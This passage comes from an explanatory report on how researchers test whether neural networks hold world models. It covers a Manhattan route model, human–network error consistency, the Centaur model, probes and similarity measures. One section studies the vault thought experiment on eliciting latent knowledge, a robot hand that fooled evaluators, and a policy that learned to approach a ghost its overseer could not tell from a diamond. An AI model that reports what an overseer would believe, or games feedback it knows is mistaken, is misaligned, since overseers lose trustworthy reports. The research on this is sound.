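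### Repairing the position

If weak position signals cause the failures, strengthening them should help. Just before an illegal turn, Beckmann and colleagues restored the signal for the true intersection or cleared the stray activity around it. Where the signal for a similar intersection had become dominant, either change cut the probability of an illegal turn by more than half. Random edits of the same size had much less effect.

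They then strengthened the correct position after every move, throughout all three of the original tests.

| | Unmodified | With the position strengthened |
|---|---|---|
| Routes without an illegal turn | 91.5% | 97.3% |
| Routes completed despite detours | 63.1% | 71.9% |
| Compression score | 0.524 | 0.691 |

(The unmodified detour score is higher than the 51% reported in 2024, which had a standard error of five points.)

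The repair eliminated about two thirds of the routes with illegal turns, a quarter of the detour failures and a third of the compression failures. This shows that the rest of the system can work better when the position is right, as we would expect if its map is sound. But the researchers supplied the true position by tracking the route themselves, so they haven't shown that the model could do this unaided. Most of the detour and compression failures remained, and some of these may have occurred because the repair added to the correct signal without clearing the stray activity.

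### Why correct positions still failed the compression test

Beckmann and colleagues inspected 146 pairs of routes from the compression test. In every pair, the model's code gave the correct shared intersection at the end of both routes, but 94 of the pairs still failed the test.

The failures came later, in the continuations. To test this, the researchers used the same 60 pairs of 12-move routes and changed only the destination. The table shows four of their seven distance bands.

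| Moves to the destination | Typical length of continuation | Illegal turns per 1,000 | Compression score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | 17 | 0.06 | 0.98 |
| 12–20 | 62 | 0.11 | 0.93 |
| 31–45 | 83 | 1.18 | 0.70 |
| 61–99 | 85 | 9.18 | 0.17 |

The two starting routes were the same in every row, and the code identified the shared intersection correctly in all but one of the 420 combinations. The scores therefore mostly reflect how reliably the model can complete a long and unusual drive, and a low score doesn't mean that the model confused the two starting points.

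The compression test can still show that the model's predictions depend on something in the earlier turns as well as on its place on the map. Only those turns differ between the two cases, so they must explain why the model accepts a step in one and rejects it in the other. The model could nevertheless encode its position accurately, just as an Othello model could encode the board accurately even if its predictions also depended on the order of play.

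A high compression score can also be misleading. Early in the training of a smaller model trained on random walks, the score reached 0.40 while fewer than 2% of the model's routes stayed on real streets. The model can pass the compression test by accepting the same impossible continuations after both routes being compared.

### The models trained on other routes

Beckmann and colleagues' detailed analysis covers the random-walk model. When they applied the same measurements to the two shortest-path models, they found much less.

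| Training routes | Intersections decoded with at least 90% accuracy | Next intersection read by a probe | Routes completed despite detours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 12.7% | 23.5% | 0.0% |
| Shortest paths with random delays | 17.1% | 12.2% | 0.2% |
| Random walks | 99.6% | 89.2% | 63.1% |

All three models predicted legal next turns more than 99% of the time, but next turns were too easy to predict for this to show which models encoded the streets accurately. The random-walk model's impossible streets didn't show that it lacked a map either, because complete routes depended on too many things besides the map.

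For the shortest-path models, the 2024 conclusion seems largely correct. Even with low figures, though, a model can contain information about position. In a separate experiment, a linear probe correctly identified the plain shortest-path model's current intersection 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the averaged codes. But when the researchers used the probe's directions to change the encoded position, the model made the predicted turn in only about a fifth of trials, compared with about a third for the averaged codes. The information is present, but there is much less evidence that the model uses it as a map. Both shortest-path models do have a working direction signal, which may help them considerably on ordinary trips.

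The amount of training can't easily explain the difference. The model trained on delayed shortest paths has the same design as the random-walk model and processed more training data, about 8.4 billion items compared with 4.7 billion, though with more repetition. The kind of route probably matters more. A shortest path never goes round the block, so the data contain few examples of what lies along the streets that a good route avoids. The recordings of the driver who always turned left at the fork have the same gap.

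Baumgartner, Burgess and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Maps in Language Models*, found a similar contrast on small grids. They trained one transformer to predict random walks and others to plan shortest paths after seeing a walk through the grid. The names of the intersections changed every time, so the models had to work out each layout from the walk. The researchers tested each layer by deleting the codes of all the earlier compass directions. For loops of four or more moves, deleting them in the early layers made the random-walk model fail, but deleting them from the eighth layer on had no effect, evidently because the model had by then combined the directions into a position. The shortest-path models depended on the directions through all 12 layers.

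Further training on random walks made one shortest-path model better at unfamiliar layouts, but it still depended on the directions in the same way. The comparison changes the task as well as the routes, since only the shortest-path models had to plan. The grids were also small, with just 16 intersections. The comparison agrees with the Manhattan results but doesn't establish their cause.

Changing what a model has to predict can also help. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) trained smaller networks on the random walks, for six passes through the data instead of one. One network learned only to predict the next turn. Another also learned to predict its next internal code from its current code and the turn, which requires turns to change the code in a somewhat regular way. In their tests, the added task raised the share of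 valid routes under detours from 85% to 95% and the compression score from 0.65 to 0.71.

Beckmann and colleagues scored both networks with the original program and found a smaller gain in compression, from 0.52 to 0.56. The additional task improved position tracking more. The code pointed to the wrong intersection at 0.24% of steps with the task, 0.56% without it, and 1.52% in the original random-walk model. All three networks have accurate intersection codes, so the differences in their driving come largely from how reliably they track their position.

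A model that Zhong and colleagues trained on shortest paths produced valid routes 99.3% of the time but had a compression score of 0.108. Training it to predict several turns ahead, with similar constraints on its internal code, raised the score to only 0.143.

People usually drive towards a destination, so their routes probably resemble shortest paths more than random walks. If so, a model trained on real drivers' routes might give good directions while representing the street map poorly. None of these experiments used such routes.

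### Does an unreliable map count as a world model?

By the 2024 paper's definition, the random-walk model has not recovered the street map, because it sometimes accepts illegal routes and sometimes rejects a continuation after one route that it accepts after another. No finding about the model's internals can change that result. Beckmann and colleagues reply that asking whether a model "has" a world model is too coarse. They prefer to ask separately whether it encodes the streets, finds its position, and chooses turns that lead to the goal, because a model can fail at one of these without failing at the others.

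The evidence that the representation is present is very strong, and the evidence that the model uses it is good, especially for position. The representation is sufficient for ordinary routes but not for long ones with distant goals. The random-walk model therefore meets this report's definition of a world model reasonably well. How much reliability the definition should also require depends partly on purpose. A taxi company that wanted directions would care about the illegal turns, whatever their cause. An engineer trying to fix them would need to know that the model encodes the streets correctly and that the position signal causes the illegal turns.

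A more ambitious hope behind the original experiment was to obtain a map of a city from route data without surveying it. The reanalysis doesn't fulfil that hope, because Beckmann and colleagues needed the real map to compute their intersection codes. They used it to identify which intersection each route had reached at every step. They showed that the network's code matches a map they already had. Extracting an unknown map from such a network would need a method that works without knowing the intersections in advance.

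## Models scored on matching human answers

Beckmann and colleagues could compare the Manhattan network's code with a real street map. Researchers who build a network as a model of human perception or thought instead try to match what people do, including their mistakes. Two systems that each recognize 96% of photographs could work in completely different ways, but if they also fail on the same photographs, they are more likely to have something in common.

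### Do networks and people misjudge the same images?

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, introduced a measure of shared mistakes that they call error consistency. Two observers, human or machine, classify the same images, and the tester counts the images on which both are right or both are wrong. Accurate observers agree on most images by chance, so the measure corrects for this. If their accuracies are p₁ and p₂ and their errors are unrelated, the expected agreement is

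expected = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

and error consistency, written κ (kappa), is

κ = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

κ is 1 for observers who are always right and wrong on the same images and 0 for observers who agree no more often than chance predicts. Two observers with 90% accuracy would by chance both be right on 81% of images and both be wrong on 1%, so they would agree on 82%. If they agree on 86%, κ is (0.86 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.22, and they are both wrong on 3% of images rather than 1%. κ doesn't depend on which wrong answer they give, so a person who calls a cat a dog and a network that calls it a lorry count as agreeing.

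The researchers compared 16 networks trained on ImageNet with people who saw each image for a fifth of a second. On ordinary photographs, people and networks were both right about 96% of the time, which left few errors to compare. Altered images were more informative. Ten people and the networks classified 1,280 cue-conflict images, which combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a car covered in fur.

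| Pair of observers | κ on cue-conflict images |
|---|---|
| Two people | 0.331 |
| A person and AlexNet, a network from 2012 | 0.080 |
| A person and ResNet-50, a standard network | 0.068 |
| A person and CORnet-S | 0.066 |
| CORnet-S and ResNet-50 | 0.711 |

CORnet-S's developers modelled it on the brain, and it scored higher than any earlier network on Brain-Score, a benchmark that partly measures how well a network's activity predicts the firing of neurons in primates. Yet its errors were almost the same as ResNet-50's and no more human. Agreement between people and networks was also close to chance on line drawings. More accurate networks agreed with people more on silhouettes but less on ordinary photographs. Geirhos and colleagues concluded that people and these networks very probably use different strategies.

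A low κ can also result from a large gap in accuracy, because two observers with very different accuracies can't share all their errors, so κ can't reach 1. On the silhouettes, people averaged 75% and networks 54%. Even if a network had failed on every image that people failed on, κ would have been at most 0.56. With accuracies of 80% and 20%, the maximum is 0.12. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) attributes at least part of the low agreement in the 2020 results to such gaps. If the tester counts the shape as the right answer on cue-conflict images, a network that goes by texture will score very badly, and κ will be low almost automatically. The accuracies alone would then show that the network uses a different cue from people.

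Random slips also lower κ. Two people who see in exactly the same way, and whose only errors come from each pressing a wrong key on a random 10% of trials, would have a κ of 0. A model's κ with people should therefore be compared with the κ between two people, not with 1.

A high κ also doesn't show that two observers use the same strategy. Geirhos and colleagues treat shared errors as necessary for a shared strategy but not sufficient, and they give the example of two sorting programs that work differently but always produce the same sorted list. Observers can also share errors because some images are harder than others. Suppose half the images are blurred, and two observers with unrelated methods get every clear image right and half of the blurred ones. Each is 75% accurate, and they agree on 75% of the images. Chance predicts 62.5% agreement, so their κ is 0.33, about the same as for two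 people looking at cue-conflict images.

Small tests make κ noisy. In a test with 160 images, like the one with line drawings, two unrelated observers of equal accuracy can reach a κ of about 0.15 by chance. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) adds that the usual estimate of κ is biased and needs correcting.

Newer networks agree with people more, though how much more depends on the task. *LAION-C* (2025) tested models trained on images from across the web on images unlike their training data. It found agreement with people between 0.15 and 0.45, but still describes the differences from people as large. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) examined Gestalt grouping, which is how people see separate elements, such as a row of dots, as belonging together. The strongest models scored between 0.54 and 0.59, while pairs of people averaged 0.489. Each model's score is an average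 over ten people, so it is fairer to compare it with one person's average agreement with the other nine. Those scores averaged 0.487, and the highest was 0.616. The best models therefore match the group about as well as its most typical members do. Because the tasks and baselines differ, these figures don't show a steady rise from the 0.07 of 2020, but agreement is no longer usually close to chance.

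### The dispute over models of human vision

The case for neural networks as models of human vision rests largely on how well they predict people's responses, or neural activity, across large sets of natural images. Bowers and Malhotra (2023) object in *Deep problems with neural network models of human vision* that good predictions don't show that a network and a person work alike.

In ordinary photographs, many cues occur together, such as a cat's shape, its fur and often the sofa it is sitting on. A network that identifies cats by their fur will therefore predict the answers of a person who identifies them by shape, just as a driving policy that brakes for cones matches a driver who brakes for obstacles. Bowers and Malhotra want researchers to run controlled experiments, as psychologists do, changing one property of the image at a time to see whether the change affects the network as it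 affects people. By this standard, they judge that current networks "account for almost no findings reported in psychology".

The cue-conflict images, which separate shape from texture, are an experiment of this type. They revealed a difference that was not apparent from 96% accuracy on ordinary photographs. The result for CORnet-S also supports the objection, since the model had a leading score for predicting neurons' responses but made errors unlike a person's.

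Supporters of the networks have two main arguments. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* says that researchers adopted deep networks because no other kind of model both works directly from images and reaches human accuracy on ImageNet, and because these networks predict neural activity best. A theory stated in words can't be scored on a new photograph. A defender can also say that a failed experiment counts against the network tested but doesn't rule out other designs or training data. Critics can answer that a claim about human vision needs support from a particular network, so the possibility of a better one doesn't help the claims made for existing ones. Bowers, Malhotra and others continued the exchange in *Clarifying status of DNNs as models of human vision*, their response to the commentaries on the original article.

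The two sides disagree less about method than this suggests. Geirhos and colleagues, who ran the experiments in which CORnet-S did poorly, still want a good model to score well on both neural and behavioural measures, including some that its developers didn't optimize. Large collections of photographs are a reasonable way to find candidate models, and controlled experiments can then test why those models succeed. The Gestalt results also make the "almost no findings" claim harder to defend in 2026, because grouping is a classic subject of perceptual psychology. However, κ can't show whether the models make human-like errors because they group elements as people do.

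### An answer key is not a person

Outside vision, many tests of human-like thinking compare a model's answers with an answer key rather than with people's answers. In *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025) put 30 questions from each of nine such tests to 117 people, on subjects such as irony, dark humour and moral permissibility. On average, people's answers matched the key only 69.7% of the time. On a test of whether a remark is supportive, they matched it 45% of the time, below the 50% expected from guessing. Participants answered on sliders instead of choosing an option, so some of the disagreement may come from converting slider positions into answers.

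Scoring against a single right answer can also favour the less human-like model. If 70% of people say that a joke is ironic and 30% say it isn't, a model that always answers "ironic" gets full marks. A model that answers "ironic" 70% of the time, as people do, gets 70%. Ying and colleagues recommend comparing models with the whole spread of human answers, along with people's errors and uncertainty.

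### Centaur

The most ambitious attempt to match people's actual choices is Centaur, which Binz, Akata and colleagues presented in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Nature, 2025). They describe it as a step towards a unified theory of the human mind. Its training data, Psych-101, contain more than 10.6 million choices by 60,092 people in 160 psychology experiments. The researchers rewrote each experiment as text. For example, a session with two slot machines begins with the instructions, followed by lines recording each key the participant pressed and the points it earned.

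Training started from Llama 3.1 70B, a language model from Meta, and adjusted only a small set of added weights, equal to 0.15% of the original number. It penalized errors only on the words that record a person's choice. This is behavioural cloning, with a transcript as the observation and a key press as the action.

The score is that method's usual loss, the average of −log q over people's choices, so a lower score is better. Binz and colleagues compared Centaur with the original Llama and with cognitive models, small mathematical models that psychologists designed for particular tasks.

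| What was new in the test | Centaur | Llama | Cognitive model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The participants | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| The story (magic carpets instead of spaceships) | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| The number of slot machines (three) | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| The subject (logical reasoning) | 1.65 | 1.92 | none |

A score of 0.44 means that Centaur typically gave the person's actual choice a probability of 64%, compared with 57% for the cognitive models. With new participants, Centaur beat the cognitive models in all but one experiment. The 0.98 in the third row is a weak baseline, because guessing at random among three machines scores 1.10. Psych-101 also includes experiments with more than three machines, but none with exactly three.

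In all these tests, the model receives the participant's earlier choices and predicts only the next one. Binz and colleagues also ran three experiments with Centaur in the participant's place, feeding its own answers back into the transcript. (They call this "open-loop", but driving researchers would call it closed-loop.) In a game with two slot machines, Centaur earned 54.1 points on average and people earned 52.8. It also showed a similar tendency to try the machine it had less information about.

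In another game, the player chooses a spaceship, lands on a planet and asks an alien for treasure. Some people repeat choices that paid off, while others work out which spaceship leads to which planet. Simulated runs of Centaur included both kinds of player and mixtures of the two, as the human data did. In a third game, Centaur predicted human players' moves with 64% accuracy and an artificial player's with 35%, and people had also been worse at predicting the artificial player.

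Binz and colleagues present the last result as evidence that Centaur fails to predict non-human behaviour. The result shows that Centaur reproduces people's difficulty with artificial players, but not that the same training on an artificial player's choices would fail. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that such training would probably succeed, because a system like Centaur can fit any data with enough statistical regularity. The paper therefore calls Centaur a step towards a model of behaviour without cognition.

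### Centaur and the brain

Binz and colleagues also claim that training on choices made Centaur's internal code more like human brain activity. They used scans of 94 people who each made 300 choices in the spaceship game, retold with magic carpets or in abstract terms. For each person and brain region, they fitted a linear formula to predict the region's activity from the model's code just before each choice and after each result. Predictions from Centaur's code correlated with the real activity more strongly than those from Llama's at every layer they compared. Predictions from the code of a conventional cognitive model were much worse.

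A second data set came from five people reading 1,000 short sentences. On this set, the advantage over Llama averaged only 0.007 in the correlation and was not statistically significant in any single layer. Binz and colleagues included this test mainly to check that the training had done no damage, and the result supports that.

The formula works like a probe that predicts brain activity instead of a fact about a scene, so it tests whether information is present in the model. Brain activity changes when a person wins treasure, and Centaur has to encode the win to predict the person's next choice. A better imitator will therefore tend to hold more of the information that also affects the brain. As with other measures of similarity between representations, a higher correlation shows that the model and the brain share information, but not that they process it in the same way.

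### What Centaur's predictions depend on

A model can score well by predicting habits alone. If a participant repeats the previous choice 80% of the time, a program that uses only this rate and the last key press scores 0.50. That would beat the cognitive models' average of 0.56 without any information about slot machines or points. In *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, Xie and Zhu tested Centaur with the task and the history of choices separated. Centaur outperformed the cognitive models even when the input described no task. On other tasks, it did worse than they did when the history was removed. Xie and Zhu attribute much of Centaur's advantage to patterns in the sequence of choices, which are the same kind of cue as the brake lamp.

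Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, went further with the four tasks on which Centaur had its largest lead. They tried three changes to the text:

- removing the instructions but keeping the record of each trial
- removing everything except the keys the participant pressed
- replacing the instructions with an order to output J every time, whatever else the text contained

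Centaur still beat the cognitive models on two of the four tasks when given only the key presses, and on all four when the instructions were missing or replaced. Liu and Ding concluded that it doesn't understand the instructions and relies on superficial statistical cues.

The result with only key presses is the most informative, because nothing in that input identifies the task. The other two inputs still contain a lot of information about it. In one task, the participant decides whether to plant trees, and the record of each trial describes the tree, the choice, the points received and the points the other choice would have earned. A person could work out the game from a few of those lines without instructions.

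The order to output J is a doubtful test for a different reason. The transcript goes on to show a participant who regularly presses another key, so even an ideal predictor of people would soon stop predicting J. If Centaur had always output J, it would have predicted this participant's choices badly. A fairer test would give real people the same instruction and compare their responses with Centaur's.

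Centaur also did significantly better on every task with the original text than with any altered version. So it uses the text, and Xie and Zhu's suggestion that its shortcut is "insensitive to psychological tasks" needs qualification. Liu and Ding suggest that the original text may help because it resembles the training data. But the patterns in Centaur's own play in the slot-machine and spaceship games are hard to produce by habit alone, because they depend on which options the player has tried and the rewards those options gave. The magic-carpet and three-machine tests are weaker evidence, since they supply each participant's earlier choices and a habit-based predictor might pass them too.

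Other critics tested whether Centaur has human limits. ArnoldIT's *The human mind in software it is alive* (2025) quotes a news story in Science in which the vision researcher Jeffrey Bowers calls the model "absurd". He and his colleagues found that it could recall up to 256 digits, whereas people usually manage about seven, and that they could prompt it to respond in one millisecond. Recalling the digits is easy for a language model because the whole list is in its input. Psych-101 includes experiments on memory for digits, where Centaur predicted participants' answers better than the cognitive model did. Evidently it could predict those answers without acquiring the memory limit that produced them. The response time is less revealing, because Centaur was trained on choices, and a time it writes down doesn't measure its own speed.

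*Centaur: A model without a theory* concludes more broadly that even a model that behaved correctly in such tests might explain nothing, because a successful prediction isn't an explanation. Bowers gives the example of an analogue and a digital clock, which can show the same time while working in completely different ways.

Binz and colleagues give a partial answer in the original Nature paper. They used Centaur to help find a theory of how people chose between two products rated by four experts of differing reliability. They prompted DeepSeek-R1, another language model, to explain the choices, and it produced the rule that people pick the product with more positive ratings and use the most reliable expert to break ties. This rule scored 181.7 on a measure of fit where lower is better, and Centaur scored 72.5, so the rule missed a predictable part of people's choices.

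The researchers then looked at choices that Centaur predicted well and the rule didn't. In every case they inspected, people had chosen the product with fewer positive ratings, apparently because a more reliable expert liked it. Replacing the strict rule with a weighted average of its two parts brought the score to 71.7, as good as Centaur's. The explanation came from this formula, which a person can read, and Centaur supplied only an estimate of how much there was to explain. Using Centaur this way doesn't require it to think like a person, but a researcher would have to check that the choices it predicts and the rule misses come from the task and not from habits.

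Binz and colleagues have said little publicly about the later experiments. Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* reports that they had not answered its questions about Liu and Ding's findings by publication. In their paper, Binz and colleagues had already conceded that turning a predictive model into a theory remained future work. Some of their critics praise Psych-101 as a valuable resource.

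### When the person is mistaken

Centaur is supposed to reproduce human errors, so recalling 256 digits counts against it. But reproducing human errors is a fault in a system meant to give us accurate information about the world, and training on human answers encourages that fault.

Christiano, Cotra and Xu described the problem in a 2021 report on eliciting latent knowledge, which means getting a network to report what its internal code contains. In their thought experiment, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault. One network predicts what the cameras will show, and its code may contain more information about the vault than the images do. A second network, the reporter, reads that code and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" It is trained on the best answers people could give after watching the video.

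Training could produce a reporter that translates the code into a true answer, or one that works out what a person watching the video would believe and gives that as its answer.

| What happens in the vault | Person watching | Translator | Simulator of the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays in place | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it in full view | No | No | No |
| A thief takes it and puts a photograph of it in front of the camera | Yes | No | Yes |

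The two reporters differ only in the last row, where the person is mistaken. If people answered 1,000 training questions and got 20 wrong, the simulator would match all 1,000 answers and the translator 980, so training would favour the simulator. If the developers found and removed the 20 errors, the two would tie, and the outcome would depend on which reporter is easier to find in training. Adding more correct answers of the same kind wouldn't break the tie.

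A probe has the same weakness if its labels come from the same people, because it is then a small reporter. The probes of Othello-GPT and the robot encoders avoided this by using labels taken from the rules of the game or from a simulator's exact state. Developers could also stage a theft with a photograph and see which answer the reporter gives. This would expose a reporter that simulates the person, but only for tricks the developers had thought of.

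Observers made a real mistake of this kind in 2017, when people judged videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, report that the evaluators sometimes approved when the hand was only in front of the ball and looked as if it was holding it. They also describe a later experiment that tests part of the vault argument on a small scale. Cloud and colleagues (2024) used a program to oversee a policy that moved towards goals. The overseer was supposed to reward reaching a diamond and not a ghost. In one version, it couldn't tell which of them the policy had reached, and the policy learned to approach the ghost.

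The experiment confirms that a policy won't learn to respect a difference if its feedback comes from an overseer who can't see that difference. It doesn't show whether the policy's code distinguished the diamond from the ghost, which is the part of the thought experiment that matters most for representation. A probe with true labels could test this. The policy also learned from rewards rather than recorded answers, although the missing information affects both kinds of training in the same way.

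Lang and Forré propose to model the evaluator's beliefs explicitly. They describe what happened in terms of features, such as whether the hand grasped the ball. For each feature, λ is how strongly it was present, ε is how strongly the person believes it was present, and R is how much the person values it. The true value of the behaviour is the sum of λ × R over the features, but the feedback is the sum of ε × R, because people can only judge what they believe they saw.

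Suppose there are two features, "grasped" and "near the ball", and a person values grasping at 1 and nearness at 0. The hand stops in front of the ball, so λ = (0, 1), but the person believes it grasped the ball, so ε = (1, 1) and the feedback is 1. A learner that matches this feedback to what really happened will infer that nearness is worth 1, while a learner that uses the person's belief instead will infer only that the two values add up to 1. In a second video, the hand is near the ball and the person can see that it holds nothing, so ε = (0, 1) and the feedback is 0. From both videos, the second learner can infer that nearness is worth 0 and grasping is worth 1.

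Lang and Forré prove more generally that the ambiguity disappears if the person's beliefs about the available observations vary enough to cover every combination of features that can occur. The learner must also know what the person believes in each case, or have a model flexible enough to represent those beliefs. They suggest adapting a large pretrained model for this purpose, but only as a preliminary proposal in a theoretical paper. In the vault example, such a learner would have to recognize that the person watching has mistaken a photograph for the diamond, which it can do only if its own representation distinguishes the two.

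## How imitation compares with other tests

In the vault example, a reporter that simulates the person watching can match human answers as well as one that translates the code truthfully, so telling them apart takes a different kind of test. Probes can check whether information is present in a system, interventions can check whether the system uses it, and closed-loop tests in altered scenes can check whether it is enough for the system to act well. Similarity measures compare how two systems organize their information. Each of these methods can mislead in a different way.

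### A probe can learn the task itself

Suppose researchers use recordings from 40 kitchens to train a probe to predict from the code which side of a table a cup is on. The probe is right on 95% of new frames from the same kitchens, but the cup never changes sides within a kitchen, so the probe may only have memorized which side goes with each kitchen. To check, the researchers toss a coin for each kitchen, label all its frames "heads" or "tails", and train a second probe of the same kind to predict that label. The tosses have nothing to do with cups, so this probe can succeed only by memorizing kitchens. If it is right on 94% of new frames, the first probe's 95% is hardly evidence that the code contains the cup's position.

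Hewitt and Liang (2019) introduced this kind of check for language models in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They used ELMo, a model that computes a code for each word in a sentence. Their probes predicted each word's part of speech from its code, choosing among 45 tags. In the control task, each distinct word has a random tag that stays the same wherever the word appears. "Run" is a noun in "a run" and a verb in "they run", but its random tag is the same in both. Selectivity is a probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

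| Probe | Part of speech | Control task | Selectivity (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All three probes do equally well on the real task, but the one with 1,000 units could have achieved most of its accuracy by memorizing words. Selectivity can also reverse a comparison between two representations. With linear probes, ELMo's first layer gave slightly higher accuracy than its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but the second gave higher selectivity (31.4 points against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that a word's identity is easier to read from the first layer, which would help a probe memorize.

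Low selectivity doesn't prove that the information is missing. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) points out that a representation may contain what the random task requires, such as the identity of each word. Its probe scored 74% on a control task, although other experiments in the paper suggested that this probe learned little by itself. In the kitchen example, a good code might well contain both the kitchen and the cup. Moving the cup from side to side within each kitchen would be a better test than coin tosses. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) instead measures the number of bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the codes. A probe that reaches high accuracy only after a lot of training gets a worse score on this measure.

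Control tasks are still a standard check. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internals of AI systems, presents them as a baseline for probes. They work best when they target a suspected shortcut. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predicted which internal states from a language model's written reasoning would produce a correct answer when copied elsewhere. Earlier states succeeded more often, so a probe could do well by using only a state's position. One control therefore shuffled the labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis did better with the true labels than with the shuffled ones.

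### An edit can work through an unused route

Even a selective probe shows only that information is present. Editing the encoded information tests whether the system uses it, as in the experiments that changed the encoded board in Othello and chess models. But *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (Makelov, Lange and colleagues, 2023) showed that an edit can produce the expected behaviour by a route the network doesn't normally use.

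An invented driving policy shows how this can happen. Three numbers in its code matter:

- u is 1 when there is an obstacle and 0 otherwise, but no later layer reads it.
- v can operate the brakes, but it is always 0 in ordinary driving.
- w is 1 when there is an obstacle and 0 otherwise, and it normally operates the brakes.

Suppose a driving system encodes the road as three numbers, (u, v, w), and brakes with strength w + 2v. The code is (0, 0, 0) on an empty road and (1, 0, 1) with an obstacle. A researcher looking for the direction in the code that represents the obstacle tries the one in which u and v rise together. The obstacle code has a component of (0.5, 0.5, 0) in that direction. Copying this component into the empty-road code makes the braking 0 + 2 × 0.5 = 1, the same as with an obstacle. The researcher concludes that this direction carries information about obstacles to the brakes.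 In ordinary driving it doesn't, because u has no effect on braking and v is always 0.

Copying u and v separately would expose the mistake, since u has no effect on the brakes and v is the same in both codes. Trying random edits of the same size, as Beckmann and colleagues did with the Manhattan model, can rule out that any disturbance would have had the same effect. It wouldn't catch this error, because the researcher chose the direction for its effect on braking. A safer way to choose a direction is to subtract the average code for empty roads from the average code for roads with obstacles. Here that gives (1, 0, 1), which leaves v unchanged and acts through w.

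The opposite mistake is to delete one direction, see no change in behaviour, and conclude that the system doesn't need the information. The network may hold a second copy elsewhere. *Refit the Probe* (2026) states in its subtitle that "single-direction ablation is not a necessity test". Training a new probe after the deletion is one way to look for a remaining copy.

### What a test in a new scene adds

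A system can use the right information but not have enough of it to handle a new situation. Testing it in altered scenes checks for this directly, but the result depends on the whole system, so a robot that locates a cup correctly and then drops it still fails. A pass also shows only that the system can handle the changes the testers thought to try. Even in unaltered scenes, a small number of attempts leaves a lot of doubt. A robot that succeeds in all 50 attempts could have a failure rate of nearly 6%, at the usual 95% confidence level, and a car that failed that often at junctions would be dangerous.

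### Comparing how two systems organize information

Representational similarity analysis can compare the codes of two systems even when nobody knows what the numbers in them mean. Researchers show both systems the same images, measure how far apart each system's codes are for every pair of images, and correlate the two lists of distances. The codes can have different lengths, and one of the systems can be a brain.

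This method can make very different systems look alike. Suppose system A responds to an object's shape, while system B responds only to a small dot that happens to be in each photograph. The dots are 0, 2 and 9 centimetres from the left edge in the photographs of a cat, a dog and a lorry, respectively. The last column shows what happens when the dots for the dog and the lorry are swapped.

| Pair | Distance in A | Distance in B | Distance in B, dots swapped |
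|---|---|---|---|
| Cat and dog | 0.2 | 2 | 9 |
| Cat and lorry | 0.9 | 9 | 2 |
| Dog and lorry | 0.8 | 7 | 7 |
| Correlation with A | | 0.99 | −0.81 |

The similarity score has gone from almost perfect to strongly negative, although neither system has changed. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2022) report experiments with artificial networks and brain recordings in *Obstacles to Inferring Mechanistic Similarity Using Representational Similarity Analysis*. They found that confounded images gave high scores to systems that demonstrably worked differently, and that the scores depended on which images they used. Bowers and Malhotra raised the same difficulty about predicting people's responses to ordinary photographs, where shape and texture go together.

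A low score is also hard to interpret. If brightness accounts for most of the distances in B's code, B could contain all of A's information about shape and the two lists would still match poorly.

### The same picture from different networks

Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, show that networks with the same outputs can be organized very differently inside. They studied small networks that each draw one picture by taking the coordinates of each pixel and returning its colour. Some came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures over many generations by choosing the ones they liked. The researchers trained others to draw the same pictures using gradient descent, the standard method.

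The two kinds of network produced essentially the same image but had very different internals. In the Picbreeder network that draws a skull, changing a single weight could open or close the mouth while the rest still looked like a skull. Changing single weights in the trained network distorted the picture without altering any one part of the face in a sensible way. Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's organization fractured and entangled.

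An imitation score on this task couldn't distinguish the networks, even though it would cover every pixel in the picture and leave no unfamiliar inputs for a later test. The difference would matter to someone who wanted to adapt the skull, since only one network has a convenient way to move the skull's mouth. A single counterexample is enough to refute the general claim that equal outputs imply equal representations. But the experiment doesn't show how large driving or language models are organized, because these networks are tiny and draw only a few pictures.

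### Agents that adapt to a changed environment

A tester can learn much more from a system's behaviour by also changing the environment or the goal. Two theorems from Google DeepMind formalise this and are the best argument that behaviour alone can sometimes establish what a system has learned.

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, consider an agent that makes one decision after a change in its environment. The change may fix a variable at some value, shift it, or apply one of several changes at random with known probabilities. Regret is the difference between the agent's expected result and the best possible one. The theorem has demanding assumptions:

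- The agent has low regret after every such change to every variable in the environment.
- The agent receives a description of the change. (This makes its task easier, so whatever it must know here it must also know when nobody tells it.)
- Its decision doesn't affect the variables that determine the result, as when a program labels a photograph.
- The best decision depends on the environment, since otherwise the agent could always do the same thing.

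Under these assumptions, for almost all environments, the agent's decisions determine a causal model of everything that influences the result. The model specifies which variables affect which others, and with what probabilities. It is exact if the agent has no regret. If the agent has a small amount of regret, the errors in the probabilities grow in proportion to the regret, and weak causal links may be impossible to detect.

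The proof works by finding where the agent switches from one decision to another. Suppose an agent chooses tomorrow's bus timetable. The fast timetable scores 1 if the road is clear and −1 if it is icy, and the slow one always scores 0. With probability q, a lorry will grit the road, after which the chance of ice is an unknown p. Otherwise, the road will certainly be icy. The expected score of the fast timetable is

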